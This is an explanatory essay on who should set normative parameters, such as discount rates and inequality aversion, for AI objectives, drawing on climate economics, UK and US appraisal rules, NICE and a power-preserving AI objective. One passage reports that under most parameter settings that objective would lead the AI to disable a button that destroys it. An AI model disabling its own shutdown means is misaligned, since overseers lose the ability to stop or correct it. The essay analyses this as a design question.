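# Who should choose normative parameters, such as discount rates and inequality aversion, for AI objectives

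## What the parameters are and how much depends on them

An objective function is a formula that scores outcomes. A human or machine planner scores the likely results of each available action and picks an action that scores high. Governments use such formulas to judge whether a dam or a vaccine programme is worth its cost, and some AI systems use them to choose what to do next. Some of the numbers in these formulas are facts or forecasts, such as the price of concrete or the chance of a flood. Others are normative parameters, whose right values depend partly on value judgements.

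Two normative parameters, the discount rate and inequality aversion, have caused most of the argument. A discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts when it comes later. Inequality aversion is how much total benefit a chooser would give up for a more equal distribution. Suppose an AI system plans repairs to a city's water pipes. Engineers can estimate the cost of each repair and the odds that each pipe will burst, and better records will improve both estimates. But they can't learn from records how many burst pipes in fifty years are as bad as one now, or whether a day without water should count for more in a poor district than in a rich one. The system needs both answers before it can rank two repair plans. Leaving out the discount rate is the same as setting it to zero, and simply adding up benefits is the same as setting inequality aversion to zero.

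Economists usually write society's objective as a social welfare function, which combines how well each person fares into one score. In most work on discounting, this function adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, multiplies the total by a weight for that date, and sums the results over time. The philosopher Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, lists what this form assumes. It counts a gain in wellbeing equally whoever receives it, which people who give priority to the worse off reject. It leaves out the interests of other animals. Its usual simplified version also treats everyone alive at one time as equally rich, so it includes only inequality between earlier and later people. Choosing this formula therefore involves some value judgements, even before anyone sets its parameters.

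### The Ramsey rule

The social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which public decision-makers reduce a future cost or benefit measured in money or consumption. It is interest run backwards. In an example from *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), £100 lent at 3% becomes £103 in a year, so £103 due next year has a present value of £100. To see what goes into the rate, climate economists often use a rule that goes back to the work of Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher of the 1920s:

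r = δ + ηg

The symbols, as Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, defines them, are these:

- r is the social discount rate.
- δ (delta) is pure time preference, the part of the rate that reduces future wellbeing only because it comes later.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, or how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.
- g is the yearly growth rate of consumption.

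The two terms on the right discount the future for different reasons. A positive δ gives less weight to a future person's wellbeing itself. The product ηg discounts future money because people are expected to be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. Someone who thinks wellbeing matters equally at every date, and so sets δ at zero, will still discount money in a growing economy. If consumption shrinks, ηg turns negative and the same person may value a future pound more than a present one.

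Suppose one person consumes twice as much as another. At η = 1, an extra dollar for the richer person counts half as much as an extra dollar for the poorer one, and at η = 2 it counts a quarter as much. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) ask how much of a dollar a government takes from the richer person could be lost before the transfer stops being worth making. The fraction is 1 − 2^(−η), which is half the dollar at η = 1 and three quarters at η = 2. Someone who would tolerate a loss of only a quarter should choose an η of about 0.4. This is why economists often read η as aversion to inequality.

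Growth is a forecast that later data can correct, but Mintz-Woo treats δ and η as normative parameters. He gives the usual range of δ as 0 to 1.5% a year and of η as 0.5 to 4, and remarks that philosophers have argued mostly about δ. However, η may matter more. At 2% growth, raising η from 1 to 2 adds two percentage points to the discount rate, which is more than the whole usual range of δ.

The best-known use of the rule is in a 2006 review of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, then head of Britain's Government Economic Service. He set δ at 0.1% a year and η at 1, and expected consumption per head to grow by 1.3% a year. The rule gives r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%.

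At a discount rate of 1.4%, a benefit of 1 million due in 100 years has a present value of 1,000,000 ÷ 1.014^100, or about 249,000. At 5%, a plausible return on capital, it is 1,000,000 ÷ 1.05^100, or about 7,600. If a measure costs 100,000 today and prevents 1 million of damage in 100 years, its benefits far exceed its cost at the first rate and fall far short of it at the second. Some economists' parameters imply rates far above 5%. Millner and Heal take two economists' answers from a survey and calculate that, at 2% growth, $1,000,000 due in 100 years is worth $1,000,000 today on one economist's parameters and $2 on the other's.

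### Stern, Nordhaus and two ways of setting the numbers

Stern's review called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Most earlier economic models had recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, had developed one of those models, DICE, in the early 1990s, and he used it to find out why Stern's recommendations differed. He reports three runs of the model in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006).

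His standard run started pure time preference at 3% a year and set η at 1, which gave an optimal carbon price for 2005 of $17.12 per ton of carbon. The second run changed only pure time preference, to Stern's 0.1%, and the price rose to $159. The third kept the 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, and the price fell to $19.55.

He chose 2.25 because, with δ at 0.1%, that value makes the model reproduce the returns on capital and the savings rates seen in real economies. If a modeller wants to match the market, choosing either δ or η determines the other. In a simplified version of the calculation, where capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%, the Ramsey rule is 5% = δ + η × 2%. An η of 1 then requires a δ of 3%, and a δ of zero requires an η of 2.5.

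The third run shows that a near-zero δ does not produce a high carbon price by itself. This is a weaker argument against someone who denies that the model must match market returns, since that person has no reason to raise η to 2.25. Discounting also does not explain the whole gap between the two economists' carbon prices. Stern's figure was $311 per ton, about twice the price in Nordhaus's second run, and Nordhaus could not explain the rest of the difference because the two teams had used different models.

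Other economists traced the disagreement to much the same source. Dasgupta (2006) examined the ethical assumptions behind the two models and pointed to δ, which Nordhaus and others had set considerably higher than Stern had. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, found that the conclusions of Stern's formal model depended mainly on a very low discount rate. He was sceptical of that rate, but he also stressed how unsure economists are about which rate to use for climate change.

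Stern and Nordhaus disagree about how to set the parameters as well as what they should be. Stern took the prescriptive approach, which sets parameters from moral reasons. He held that a person's wellbeing should not count for less because of when that person lives, and he discounted it by 0.1% a year only to account for the chance that humanity dies out before the benefits arrive. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach, which sets parameters from observed preferences and markets. He treated climate policy as an investment that should earn what other investments earn, and Mintz-Woo puts his social discount rates at 4% to 6%. Mintz-Woo also warns against the common mistake of comparing those rates with Stern's 0.1%, which is a δ and applies to wellbeing. The comparable figure is Stern's r of 1.4%.

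Besides citing market data, Nordhaus examined what a near-zero δ would imply in other cases. Suppose scientists found that a quirk in the climate would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about 15% of a year's world consumption now, some $7 trillion, to remove it. In DICE, the same assumptions almost doubled the world's net savings rate and cut present consumption by about 14%, to benefit people whom Stern himself expected to be many times richer. Nordhaus added that equal treatment of generations is only one moral position among several. One might instead ask each generation to leave at least as much capital as it inherited, or ask society to do the best it can for its poorest generation, and these principles lead to quite different climate policies.

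The descriptive approach also has problems. Millner and Heal note that the longest government bonds typically run for 30 years, so there is no market price for a safe payment due in a century. People who are not yet born cannot trade. Market prices also leave out the damage from emissions, and a government that taxed emissions would change the market rates it had planned to use. Economists often call the descriptive approach "positive" and the moral approach "normative", but Millner and Heal consider both labels highly misleading. To take a discount rate from the market, someone must first decide that market prices ought to guide public choices, and then decide how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others.

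Mintz-Woo fairly describes the disagreement as one between two kinds of impartiality. The descriptive approach is impartial between the preferences of people now alive, while the prescriptive approach is impartial between benefits at different dates. They conflict because many living people want benefits sooner, even when waiting would bring them more. Choosing between the approaches therefore partly answers the question of who should choose the discount rate. If the rate is taken from the market, today's savers and investors decide it, and those with more money have more influence. If it is set by moral reasons, the decision belongs to whoever judges which reasons are good.

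### Discount factors in AI planning

AI researchers usually express impatience as a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which a planner multiplies value for each step of delay. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. If a task has no fixed end and γ equals 1, the sum of all future rewards can grow without limit, and the planner cannot compare two plans that both add up to infinity. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. An engineer may therefore choose a value of γ below 1 solely to make the calculation work.

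With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a benefit 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The effect on people depends on how long a step lasts.

| Length of one step | Time until the weight falls to 0.37 | Weight of a benefit one year away |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | about 4 days | practically zero |
| One day | 100 days | 0.026 |
| One month | 8 years and 4 months | 0.89 |
| One year | 100 years | 0.99 |

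With γ = 0.99, a planner that takes one step a day gives a benefit a year from now less than 3% of its present weight. Because γ multiplies the score itself and not a sum of money, it corresponds to δ in climate economics, not r, and for any given step γ = 1/(1 + δ). With yearly steps, 0.99 corresponds to a pure time preference of about 1% a year, well inside the range that economists use. With daily steps, it corresponds to about 3,800% a year. To match Stern's 0.1%, the daily planner would need a γ of about 0.999997.

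The discount factor matters when an action's effects outlast the period to which the planner gives significant weight. It doesn't matter for a robot that finishes stacking boxes within a minute. But if the water system from the start of this section planned in daily steps with a discount factor of 0.99, it would neglect almost any repair whose benefits lay more than a year or two ahead. Its owners might never learn that a moral choice had been made for them through a technical setting.

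### An AI objective with its value judgements in view

Heitzig and Potham (2026) make such choices explicit in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they design an objective for an AI system that must deal with many people at once. The objective clearly draws on welfare economics. The system tries to keep people able to attain a wide range of goals that they might have, an ability they call power, rather than to learn what each person wants. The work is theoretical and consists of proofs about the objective and analyses of small imagined situations.

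The objective builds up its score in stages, and normative parameters enter at each one.

The calculation begins with one person and one possible goal. It takes the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, and multiplies it by a discount factor for each step of delay. A lower factor gives relatively more weight to goals that people can reach soon.

The next quantity is one person's power across all their possible goals, measured in bits. A person who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit of power, a person who can choose among four has 2 bits, and a person with only one possible outcome has 0. The reliability parameter ζ (zeta) sets how much better a sure option is than an uncertain one. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. With that value, a person who could pursue any of four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has 0 bits, the same as a person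 with only one possible outcome.

The calculation then combines everyone's power at a given moment into one figure. Inequality aversion, written ξ (xi), controls this step, and a higher value better protects the people with the least power.

The last stage combines power across time and across possible outcomes. A second discount factor sets how much future power counts relative to present power. Two more parameters set the aversion to inequality across time, which favours a steady level of power over a fluctuating one, and the aversion to uncertainty, which favours plans with more predictable results. The designers must also decide how strongly the system should maximize its score, because strong maximization is risky if the measure of power leaves out something important, as they expect it will.

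Small changes in these numbers can change what the system does. In one of the imagined situations, a person orders the system to do A or B but makes a mistake 10% of the time. The system can ask for confirmation, which catches errors but takes time. Heitzig and Potham find that with a discount factor of 0.99 on the person's goals, the system should ask once before acting. If we put 0.9 into their formula instead, the system obeys immediately, and with 0.999 it asks twice.

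The discount factor can also help determine whether people keep the means to destroy the system. For most parameter settings, the system would leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently end its help to people. It would leave both buttons working if the chance of destruction at each step were small enough, but the more weight the objective puts on later power, the smaller that chance has to be.

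Heitzig and Potham prove that, for some values of ξ, no gain to a group of other people can make up for one person's loss of their last bit of choice (Corollary 4.1). The proof is simple arithmetic. Each person adds a penalty of 2^(−ξ × bits) to a total that the system is designed to keep low. A person with 0 bits adds 1, a person with 1 bit adds 2^(−ξ), and a person with boundless power adds almost nothing.

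If one person and k others each start with 1 bit, their penalties sum to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If that one person then drops to 0 bits while the others gain, that person's penalty becomes 1. The others' penalties stay above zero however much they gain, so the new total is always above 1. The change therefore makes things worse whenever the old total was at most 1, which is the case when k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

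At ξ = 1 the largest such k is 1, so no gain to one other person can outweigh the loss. At ξ = 3 it is 7, and at ξ = 10 it is 1,023. With one more person in the group, a modest gain to each can outweigh the loss. At ξ = 3, the gains would outweigh the loss if eight others each went from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, or from two sure options to more than four. At ξ = 10, 1,024 people would each need the same gain.

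The guarantee applies only when the others already have 1 bit each. If one of them starts with no choice (0 bits), raising that person to 2 bits outweighs the first person's fall from 1 bit to 0 at any value of ξ. The parameter protects whoever has least, but it does not give anyone a right to keep what they have.

Heitzig and Potham concede that this degree of inequality aversion may look extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Their axioms require only that ξ be greater than zero. The mathematics can express exactly, but cannot settle, whether the gains of seven people or a thousand people can be worth one person's last choice.

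Somebody has to choose these parameters before an AI system that depends on them can run, and there are four main kinds of proposal for who it should be. Those with authority over the system, either its designers or the governments that regulate them, could set the numbers. Experts in economics and ethics could recommend them. Researchers could survey the public and infer the numbers from people's answers. Or a small group of citizens, chosen partly by lot, could hear evidence and deliberate before deciding. Few studies have asked anyone to set such numbers for an AI system. Most of the evidence on these proposals comes from climate and health policy, where officials have had to choose discount rates and weigh gains to some people against losses to others for decades.

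## The case for designers and governments

The simplest proposal is to let the people who build an AI system, or who run the policy it serves, set its normative parameters, since they already make most of the other decisions about it. The public can also hold them to account for the result, which it can't do with a few thousand anonymous survey respondents. If a water company's planning system neglects poor districts, residents can complain to the company, a regulator can fine it, and voters can remove a government that let it happen.

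There are also practical reasons to let designers or governments choose. The parameters have to be consistent with one another, and a single office that sets all of them is more likely to notice when they aren't. That office can also make a decision when planners can't wait for experts to agree. Economists and philosophers have disagreed about pure time preference since Ramsey's day.

The strength of this case depends on how designers and governments choose these parameters. Some have published their reasons in enough detail to check.

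### How far axioms take a designer

A designer can use principles to choose some numbers instead of picking them all by taste. Heitzig and Potham start from axioms, conditions that they think an acceptable objective should meet, and prove which formulas meet them.

For inequality between people, the first two conditions are that the score depends on how much power people have, not on who they are, and that it rises whenever anyone gains power. The third is that a person who has the same power under two options does not affect which option ranks higher. Together, these conditions mean the score must be based on a sum, where some function converts each person's power into a number to be added.

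The next condition is that the ranking of options stays the same if everyone's chances of reaching their goals shrink by the same proportion. Only three kinds of function meet this condition. The first gives each further bit of power more weight than the last, which favours people who already have a lot. The second adds up everyone's bits, and the third gives each further bit less weight than the last.

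A condition long familiar in welfare economics requires the score to rise when some power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. Only the third function meets this condition, so the axioms determine the form of the equation and require inequality aversion, ξ, to be positive.

The axioms don't fix the strength of inequality aversion, since ξ = 1 and ξ = 0.1 both satisfy all of them. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each and one of them loses it. At ξ = 1, no gain to the other person can make up for the loss, but at ξ = 0.1, it is enough if the other person has slightly more than four sure options. A company that announces only that its system is averse to inequality therefore tells the public very little about how the system would treat them.

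The axioms restrict the treatment of time and uncertainty even less. For each, they allow a formula that penalises variation, one that ignores it and one that rewards it. Heitzig and Potham choose the first because they want the system to keep people's power steady and its results predictable. These aims are sensible, but they are the designers' choice rather than a consequence of the proof.

Axioms can also contain the judgement in dispute. One of them, called impatience, requires that power count for more the sooner people have it, which forces the discount factor on future power below 1. Stern would presumably have rejected it as a moral principle. The mathematics doesn't require it here either, because the model has a limited number of steps and its totals stay finite without discounting. The practical effect may be small, as the axiom permits a discount factor as close to 1 as the designer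 likes. Anyone who objects can still find the axiom in print and challenge it, which isn't possible with most technical settings.

### Convenience as a reason

Heitzig and Potham recommend values for two parameters, mostly for formal reasons. The first is the reliability parameter, ζ. A person who fully controls which of four outcomes happens has 2 bits of power. If chance alone picks the outcome, the formula gives the person (1 − ζ) × 2 bits. They think this should equal −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it, so ζ = 2. They add that this value simplifies a related formula in information theory.

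The second is ρ, the aversion to uncertainty. With ρ = 1, a computer can work out the score of a situation from the scores of the situations that might come next. With any other value, the computer has to consider whole possible futures instead.

Neither argument is about what matters to people. At ζ = 2, eight goals that each have a 50% chance of success give a person as much power as two certain ones, while at ζ = 3 it takes sixteen such goals. Someone deciding whether to give up a secure job for several uncertain prospects might have a view on which figure is closer to the truth, and the symmetry of the formula would give them little reason to change it.

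Designers can sometimes reasonably choose a normative parameter because it makes the objective easier to compute. An objective that no computer can evaluate protects nobody, and if a system would act the same way at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, little is lost by choosing 1. But designers would have to check this, which they can do by calculating small cases exactly at several values of ρ and publishing the decisions that change. Heitzig and Potham call for research on what their parameters do. If the decisions change substantially, the choice affects how much risk other people bear, and designers owe those people a better reason for it than ease of computation.

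### Objectives for AI tax policy

Designers have already weighed equality against output in at least one well-known system, the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce first described in 2020. It was a simulated economy in which a planner learned to set taxes and workers learned to change how they earned money in response. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that the planner found tax policies that scored higher on social welfare than standard ones.

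The designers defined "social welfare" when they wrote the planner's objective. One version multiplied an index of equality by total output. Under that formula, raising the index from 0.5 to 0.6 was worth losing up to a sixth of all output. If the designers had squared the index first, the same increase would have been worth losing up to 31%. The planner found the tax rates by trial and error, but that process could not determine which trade-off was right.

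The AI Economist set taxes only for simulated workers. Mökander and Schroeder describe a thought experiment in which a state lets an AI system set real taxes to reduce inequality. The system tries out policies on the population and keeps adjusting them based on how people respond. Before it starts, policymakers must define its goal, decide which taxes and exemptions it may change, and choose the data it may use. A system designed only to minimise inequality could succeed by making everyone equally poor, so Mökander and Schroeder suggest a constraint such as the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst off.

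They see one clear benefit for democracy. Politicians can praise fairness without saying how much of it they want, but an optimiser needs a formula, which the public can read and dispute. This is a good argument for having governments set the parameters openly. But in the same thought experiment, a system that constantly experiments on taxpayers learns to shape their behaviour and attitudes as well as to predict them. This raises a problem for the argument, because voters are supposed to hold the government to account for the objective, and the system pursuing that objective would have partly shaped their views.

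### Official discount rates in the United States and Britain

Governments have published discount rates for decades, so their record shows what accountability does to such a number in practice.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the president, told agencies in 2003 to assess new rules using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. In November 2023, under President Biden, it replaced these with a main rate of 2%. It also gave agencies a value of 1.4 for η, used to weight gains to people on different incomes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 guidance and bring back the 2003 version. A benefit of $1 million due in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%.

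After voters changed the government, the new government changed the numbers, which is how defenders of accountability say it should work. However, the evidence about the worth of future benefits had not changed nearly as much in under fifteen months. A regulation that protects a coastline for a century needs a discount rate that lasts longer than one presidency, and an AI system that plans over decades would need one too. The people with the most at stake in that rate are also too young to vote or not yet born.

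Britain has had the opposite problem. According to HM Treasury, in 2003 it stopped basing its discount rate on the returns available to private investors and instead used the Ramsey rule to derive a rate of 3.5%. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* still gave that figure in February 2026, although the growth forecast used to calculate it was the average for 1949 to 1999.

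Pressure for a change came largely from outside London. Regional leaders had complained for years that the official appraisal rules held back investment in their areas, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). After reviewing the rules, the Treasury commissioned two economists to examine the discount rate, particularly whether it undervalued the long-term benefits of large projects. Their report, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), recommended 3%. On 4 September the Treasury said it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and the University of York (2026) gives the new headline rate as 3%. The Treasury added its formal response to the review's official page on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

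The old rate and the recommended one break down as follows.

| Part of the rate | Old rate | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Allowance for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding, after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The lower growth forecast reduces the rate and the higher η raises it. Their net effect disappears in rounding, so the entire half-point cut comes from the allowance for disasters. If a severe slump is possible, a safe future benefit is worth more, because it might arrive when people badly need it. The 1% for risk used to cover catastrophes and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. Freeman and Groom keep the 1%, but now because most public projects bring the most benefit when the country is already doing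 well.

Their review also supports the argument that one office should set all the parameters. The Treasury had been using two values for nearly the same judgement. When it compared people alive today, it used an inequality aversion of 1.3, so a pound counted about 2.5 times as much for someone with half another person's income. When it compared people at different dates, it used an η of 1, so the pound counted only twice as much. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, partly for simplicity. Separate committees for discounting and inequality could easily have left the mismatch in place, though the Treasury had also left it there as a single office.

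A government that wants to build more has a motive to prefer a lower discount rate, and Reuters described the cut as part of a plan to boost investment. The independent review offers some protection against that motive. It raised η, which by itself makes long-term projects look worse, and rejected a separate discount rate for poorer regions. It proposed helping those regions by giving more weight to benefits for people on low incomes.

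### NICE and the cost of being right

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service in England should pay for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. It discounted both costs and health benefits at 3.5% a year.

NICE's *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021) found that the best evidence supported a discount rate of 1.5%, rather than the Treasury's 3.5%. Two percentage points of the Treasury's rate reflected the expectation that people would grow richer, and NICE gave weight to the argument that this is no reason to discount health. Although an extra pound matters less to a richer person, an extra year of health may well matter just as much.

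NICE still kept 3.5%, possibly because a lower rate would strain the health service's budget. For example, if a single dose of a gene therapy gives a patient one extra QALY every year for 40 years, the benefit is about 21 QALYs when discounted at 3.5% and about 30 at 1.5%. If NICE accepts a price of up to £30,000 per QALY, the most it could pay rises from about £640,000 to about £900,000. Because the budget is fixed, the difference would come out of other patients' care.

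NICE said that its review could not settle the effects on spending, and referred the matter to wider policy discussions, including those on the Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing and Access. Under this agreement with the government, drug companies paid back part of their sales if the health service's bill for branded medicines grew too fast. A lower discount rate would have raised the prices that NICE could accept at a time when the scheme was meant to limit total spending. In its account, NICE didn't suggest that the industry blocked the change, and makers of long-lasting treatments stood to gain from it. NICE's January 2022 methods manual kept 3.5% as the standard rate, with 1.5% available in exceptional cases.

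A public body is right to worry about its budget, but the discount rate is a poor tool for controlling spending. If 1.5% is the correct rate and the health service can't afford the result, it could pay less per QALY for every treatment. Keeping the rate at 3.5% to save money puts the burden on treatments whose benefits come late, though the budget problem has nothing to do with timing.

In the same review, NICE had to decide how much extra weight to give to treatments for severe disease. It had evidence that the public wanted some extra weight, but not enough to say how much. It therefore took the extra weight it had been giving to end-of-life treatments and spread it over severe diseases in general. One option multiplied QALYs by 1.2 for severe conditions and 1.7 for the most severe, and another used 1.25 and 1.5. Applied to past decisions, these options gave average weights of 1.119 and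 1.117, compared with 1.125 under the old rule. NICE was in much the same position as a designer whose axioms fix the sign of a parameter but not its size, and it used the existing level of spending to set the size.

NICE postponed a decision on health inequality. It had evidence that people would accept less health in total if more of it went to disadvantaged groups, but it wanted more work done before adding a formal adjustment. Its committees could still consider inequality case by case, but in the calculation a QALY still counted the same whoever received it.

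Freeman and Groom have since recommended that Treasury guidance drop the separate 1.5% discount rate for health. They would convert health into money, let its value rise as people get richer, and discount it like everything else. If the value of health rises by 2% a year, discounting it at 3.5% has almost the same effect as discounting a constant value at 1.5%. The moral claim that health keeps its worth would then be built into the monetary value of health instead of the discount rate, so a reader who looks only at discount rates would miss it.

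### Giving users a dial

Perhaps neither designers nor governments need to choose these parameters, if users can set them. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder explains when this can work in *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?* Some value judgements are user-assessable, which means that users can adjust for them after the calculation is finished. Others are fixed, which means that nobody can change them without going back to the raw data.

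His main example is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which measures the health lost to a disease or an accident. A health minister who has undiscounted DALYs and knows roughly when the losses occur can apply whatever discount rate she prefers, but the designers of the measure fix the life expectancy it uses. Suppose two women die in car accidents at the age of 40, one in Kigali and one in Paris. If the measure uses local life expectancy, the death in Kigali counts as the smaller loss, because people in Rwanda die younger. The DALY's designers thought this unfair and gave both women the same life expectancy. A minister who disagreed would need separate figures for every age, sex and place to reverse that decision. When two researchers tested the DALY's value judgements in 2004, they could recalculate the results with other discount rates but not with other life expectancies.

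Schroeder concludes that economists should take a position on fixed values even when they are unsure of the right one, because users can't change these values themselves. He counts equality among the fixed values, because weighting health by who receives it requires data on individuals. On user-assessable values, he thinks economists often have reason to stay neutral. Freeman and Groom want a single official rate, with no alternative results at δ = 0, but they would allow some neutrality by publishing the undiscounted benefits of very long projects, so that people can argue about fairness between generations separately.

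Schroeder was writing about measures that inform a human decision, and his distinction between fixed and adjustable values applies differently to an AI system that acts. A minister can re-discount a table of benefits before choosing a policy, but an AI planner's list of pipes to repair already depends on its discount factor, and the list doesn't show which pipes the planner would have chosen with another factor. If the system was trained with one discount factor, changing it may mean retraining. Discounting then becomes a fixed value, and on Schroeder's reasoning the designers must take a position on it. It would be adjustable again if users could change the discount factor before the system plans.

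He doubts that such settings can remove the need for a decision. The DALY alone contains more than a dozen value judgements, each with several defensible answers, and a tool that offered them all would be far too complicated. Most people would also look only at the main result, so whoever chose the default would in effect choose for them. Both objections apply to Heitzig and Potham's objective, which has seven adjustable parameters, and few users could say how raising ζ from 2 to 3 would affect them.

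Who should choose a setting also depends on whose interests it affects. There is little reason not to let people choose the discount factor on their own goals, which helps determine how often a system asks them to confirm an order. But a landlord who could set inequality aversion, ξ, for a building's management system would be deciding how much the tenants' losses count. Similarly, government departments that could choose their own discount rates would be tempted to pick ones that favoured their own projects. Freeman and Groom would let rates differ only for timing and risk, on a basis that the Treasury sets for everyone.

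A designer could instead let users choose ξ only within limits, for example by setting a minimum of 3, but would then have to justify that minimum.

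## The case for experts

A designer who has to justify a minimum level of inequality aversion could ask people who have spent years studying such questions. Governments already consult specialists on discount rates. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) lists the United States, Norway, France, Britain and the Netherlands among the countries whose governments have done so since the Stern Review.

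One reason to ask specialists is that the effects of a normative parameter are hard to see. A δ of 1% a year sounds small, but it removes most of the weight of wellbeing a century from now. Specialists know this, and they know how δ interacts with growth forecasts and the treatment of risk. Drupp and colleagues point out that specialists have spent far more time on these problems than the public has, and compare them to members of the committees that set interest rates.

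The comparison with central bankers is only partly fair. Later figures can show whether a central banker misjudged inflation, but not that a δ of 1% was too high. Specialists clearly know more than other people about how each parameter affects the results, but it is much more controversial whether they also know better which value is right.

### Whether moral philosophers are moral experts

Moral philosophers are the obvious people to consult on normative parameters. A 2016 essay on Oxford University Press's blog argues that when philosophers reason their way to conclusions most of their contemporaries find objectionable, we should start by presuming they have a good case. Its examples are John Stuart Mill on women's rights and Peter Singer on animal rights. But these examples are favourable to philosophers, and Aristotle reasoned his way to the view that some people are slaves by nature.

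The philosopher David Archard takes the opposite view in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), but he rejects four common arguments for it: that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can tell who the moral experts are, that morality isn't objective enough to have experts, and that ordinary people don't follow experts' moral advice anyway. He argues instead that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by. Gordon rejects that argument too in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard* (2014).

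Part of the dispute is over whether someone can understand a moral problem better than other people without judging it better. Many philosophers think so, and conclude that their profession should have no special authority over moral decisions. *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* challenges this view, arguing that, other things being equal, people who understand a problem better will also judge it better. Most of the philosophers who took part in an international survey, *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, believed that philosophers are better at both, but they have a stake in the answer.

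The case for experts is persuasive where there are arguments to understand. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether a person's wellbeing should count for less because it comes later, and someone who knows that debate can avoid some bad arguments. It is less clear what knowledge would give a philosopher reason to favour an inequality aversion (η) of 2 over 1.5.

### Where moral theory runs out

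Mintz-Woo builds on this difficulty. He thinks that setting δ and η requires moral expertise, but that moral philosophers are the wrong people to provide it.

He first argues that even the descriptive approach needs expert judgement. Economists get different estimates of η when they infer it from people's behaviour by different methods. Real preferences are also very unlikely to fit a single constant η, which economists use because it keeps calculations manageable, so somebody has to decide how to reduce the evidence to one number.

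Mintz-Woo then argues that moral theory, in the narrow sense of arguments from moral principles, can support a few special values, which he calls critical values. If wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, δ must be 0. If only total consumption matters, η is 0, and if only the worst-off generation matters, η is infinite. But he says no philosophical argument picks out an η of 2. Utilitarianism, for example, requires a planner to maximise wellbeing but doesn't specify how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

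Mintz-Woo also suspects that philosophers favour critical values partly because they know how to argue for them. This is the "law of the instrument": a boy given a hammer finds that everything needs pounding. Mintz-Woo doesn't claim that the critical values are wrong, and a philosopher could fairly reply that a value backed by a good argument is better than one without.

Mintz-Woo also thinks that δ and η should be set by the same method, because a planner can offset a lower δ with a higher η, as Nordhaus did. Dasgupta had criticised Stern for taking δ from moral philosophers and η from consumers' behaviour. Mintz-Woo builds on this criticism to argue that if philosophers should set δ, they should also set η. He finds it implausible that they should set η, so he concludes that they shouldn't set δ either. He grants that some people will prefer to reverse the argument and let philosophers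 set both.

This is the weakest part of his case, because δ and η are interchangeable only while growth stays the same. A δ of 3% with an η of 1 and a δ of zero with an η of 2.5 both match a 5% return at 2% growth, but if growth stops, the first pair gives a rate of 3% and the second gives zero. The pairs also imply different weights for people alive today. If one person consumes half as much as another, an extra pound for the poorer person counts twice as much as one for the richer person under the first pair, and almost six times as much under the second. Because the two parameters concern different questions, it can be reasonable to consult different people about them.

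Dasgupta's criticism still counts somewhat against Stern's particular choice. As Mintz-Woo notes, consumers' behaviour at most shows how people want to spread consumption over their own lives. In public policy, η also determines how much one person's gain counts relative to another's, which nobody can observe from what people buy or save.

Mintz-Woo concludes that the best judges are people who know, in theory and in practice, what happens when the parameters change, since others have little feel for the difference between one value and another. He would give more weight to the intuitions of people with this experience, and might even treat them as the moral experts on discounting. Philosophers would still examine the methods and question the formula's moral assumptions, such as that gains to some people can offset losses to others.

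### Familiarity and authority

An anaesthetist knows better than any patient what a larger dose will do, but the patient can still decide how much pain to accept to stay alert. Modellers' knowledge of discounting may be similar. For each value of η, they can tell a minister how much of a transfer to a poorer person could be lost before the transfer stops being worth making. Once the minister knows this, it isn't obvious why the modeller's opinion of the trade-off should count for more than hers.

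Mintz-Woo could answer that not everything a modeller knows fits into a briefing. Someone who has run a model hundreds of times may notice that a value that looks fair in one case has terrible results in another. This is a good reason to have modellers check other people's choices, and perhaps to give their judgement extra weight, but it doesn't show that they should decide alone.

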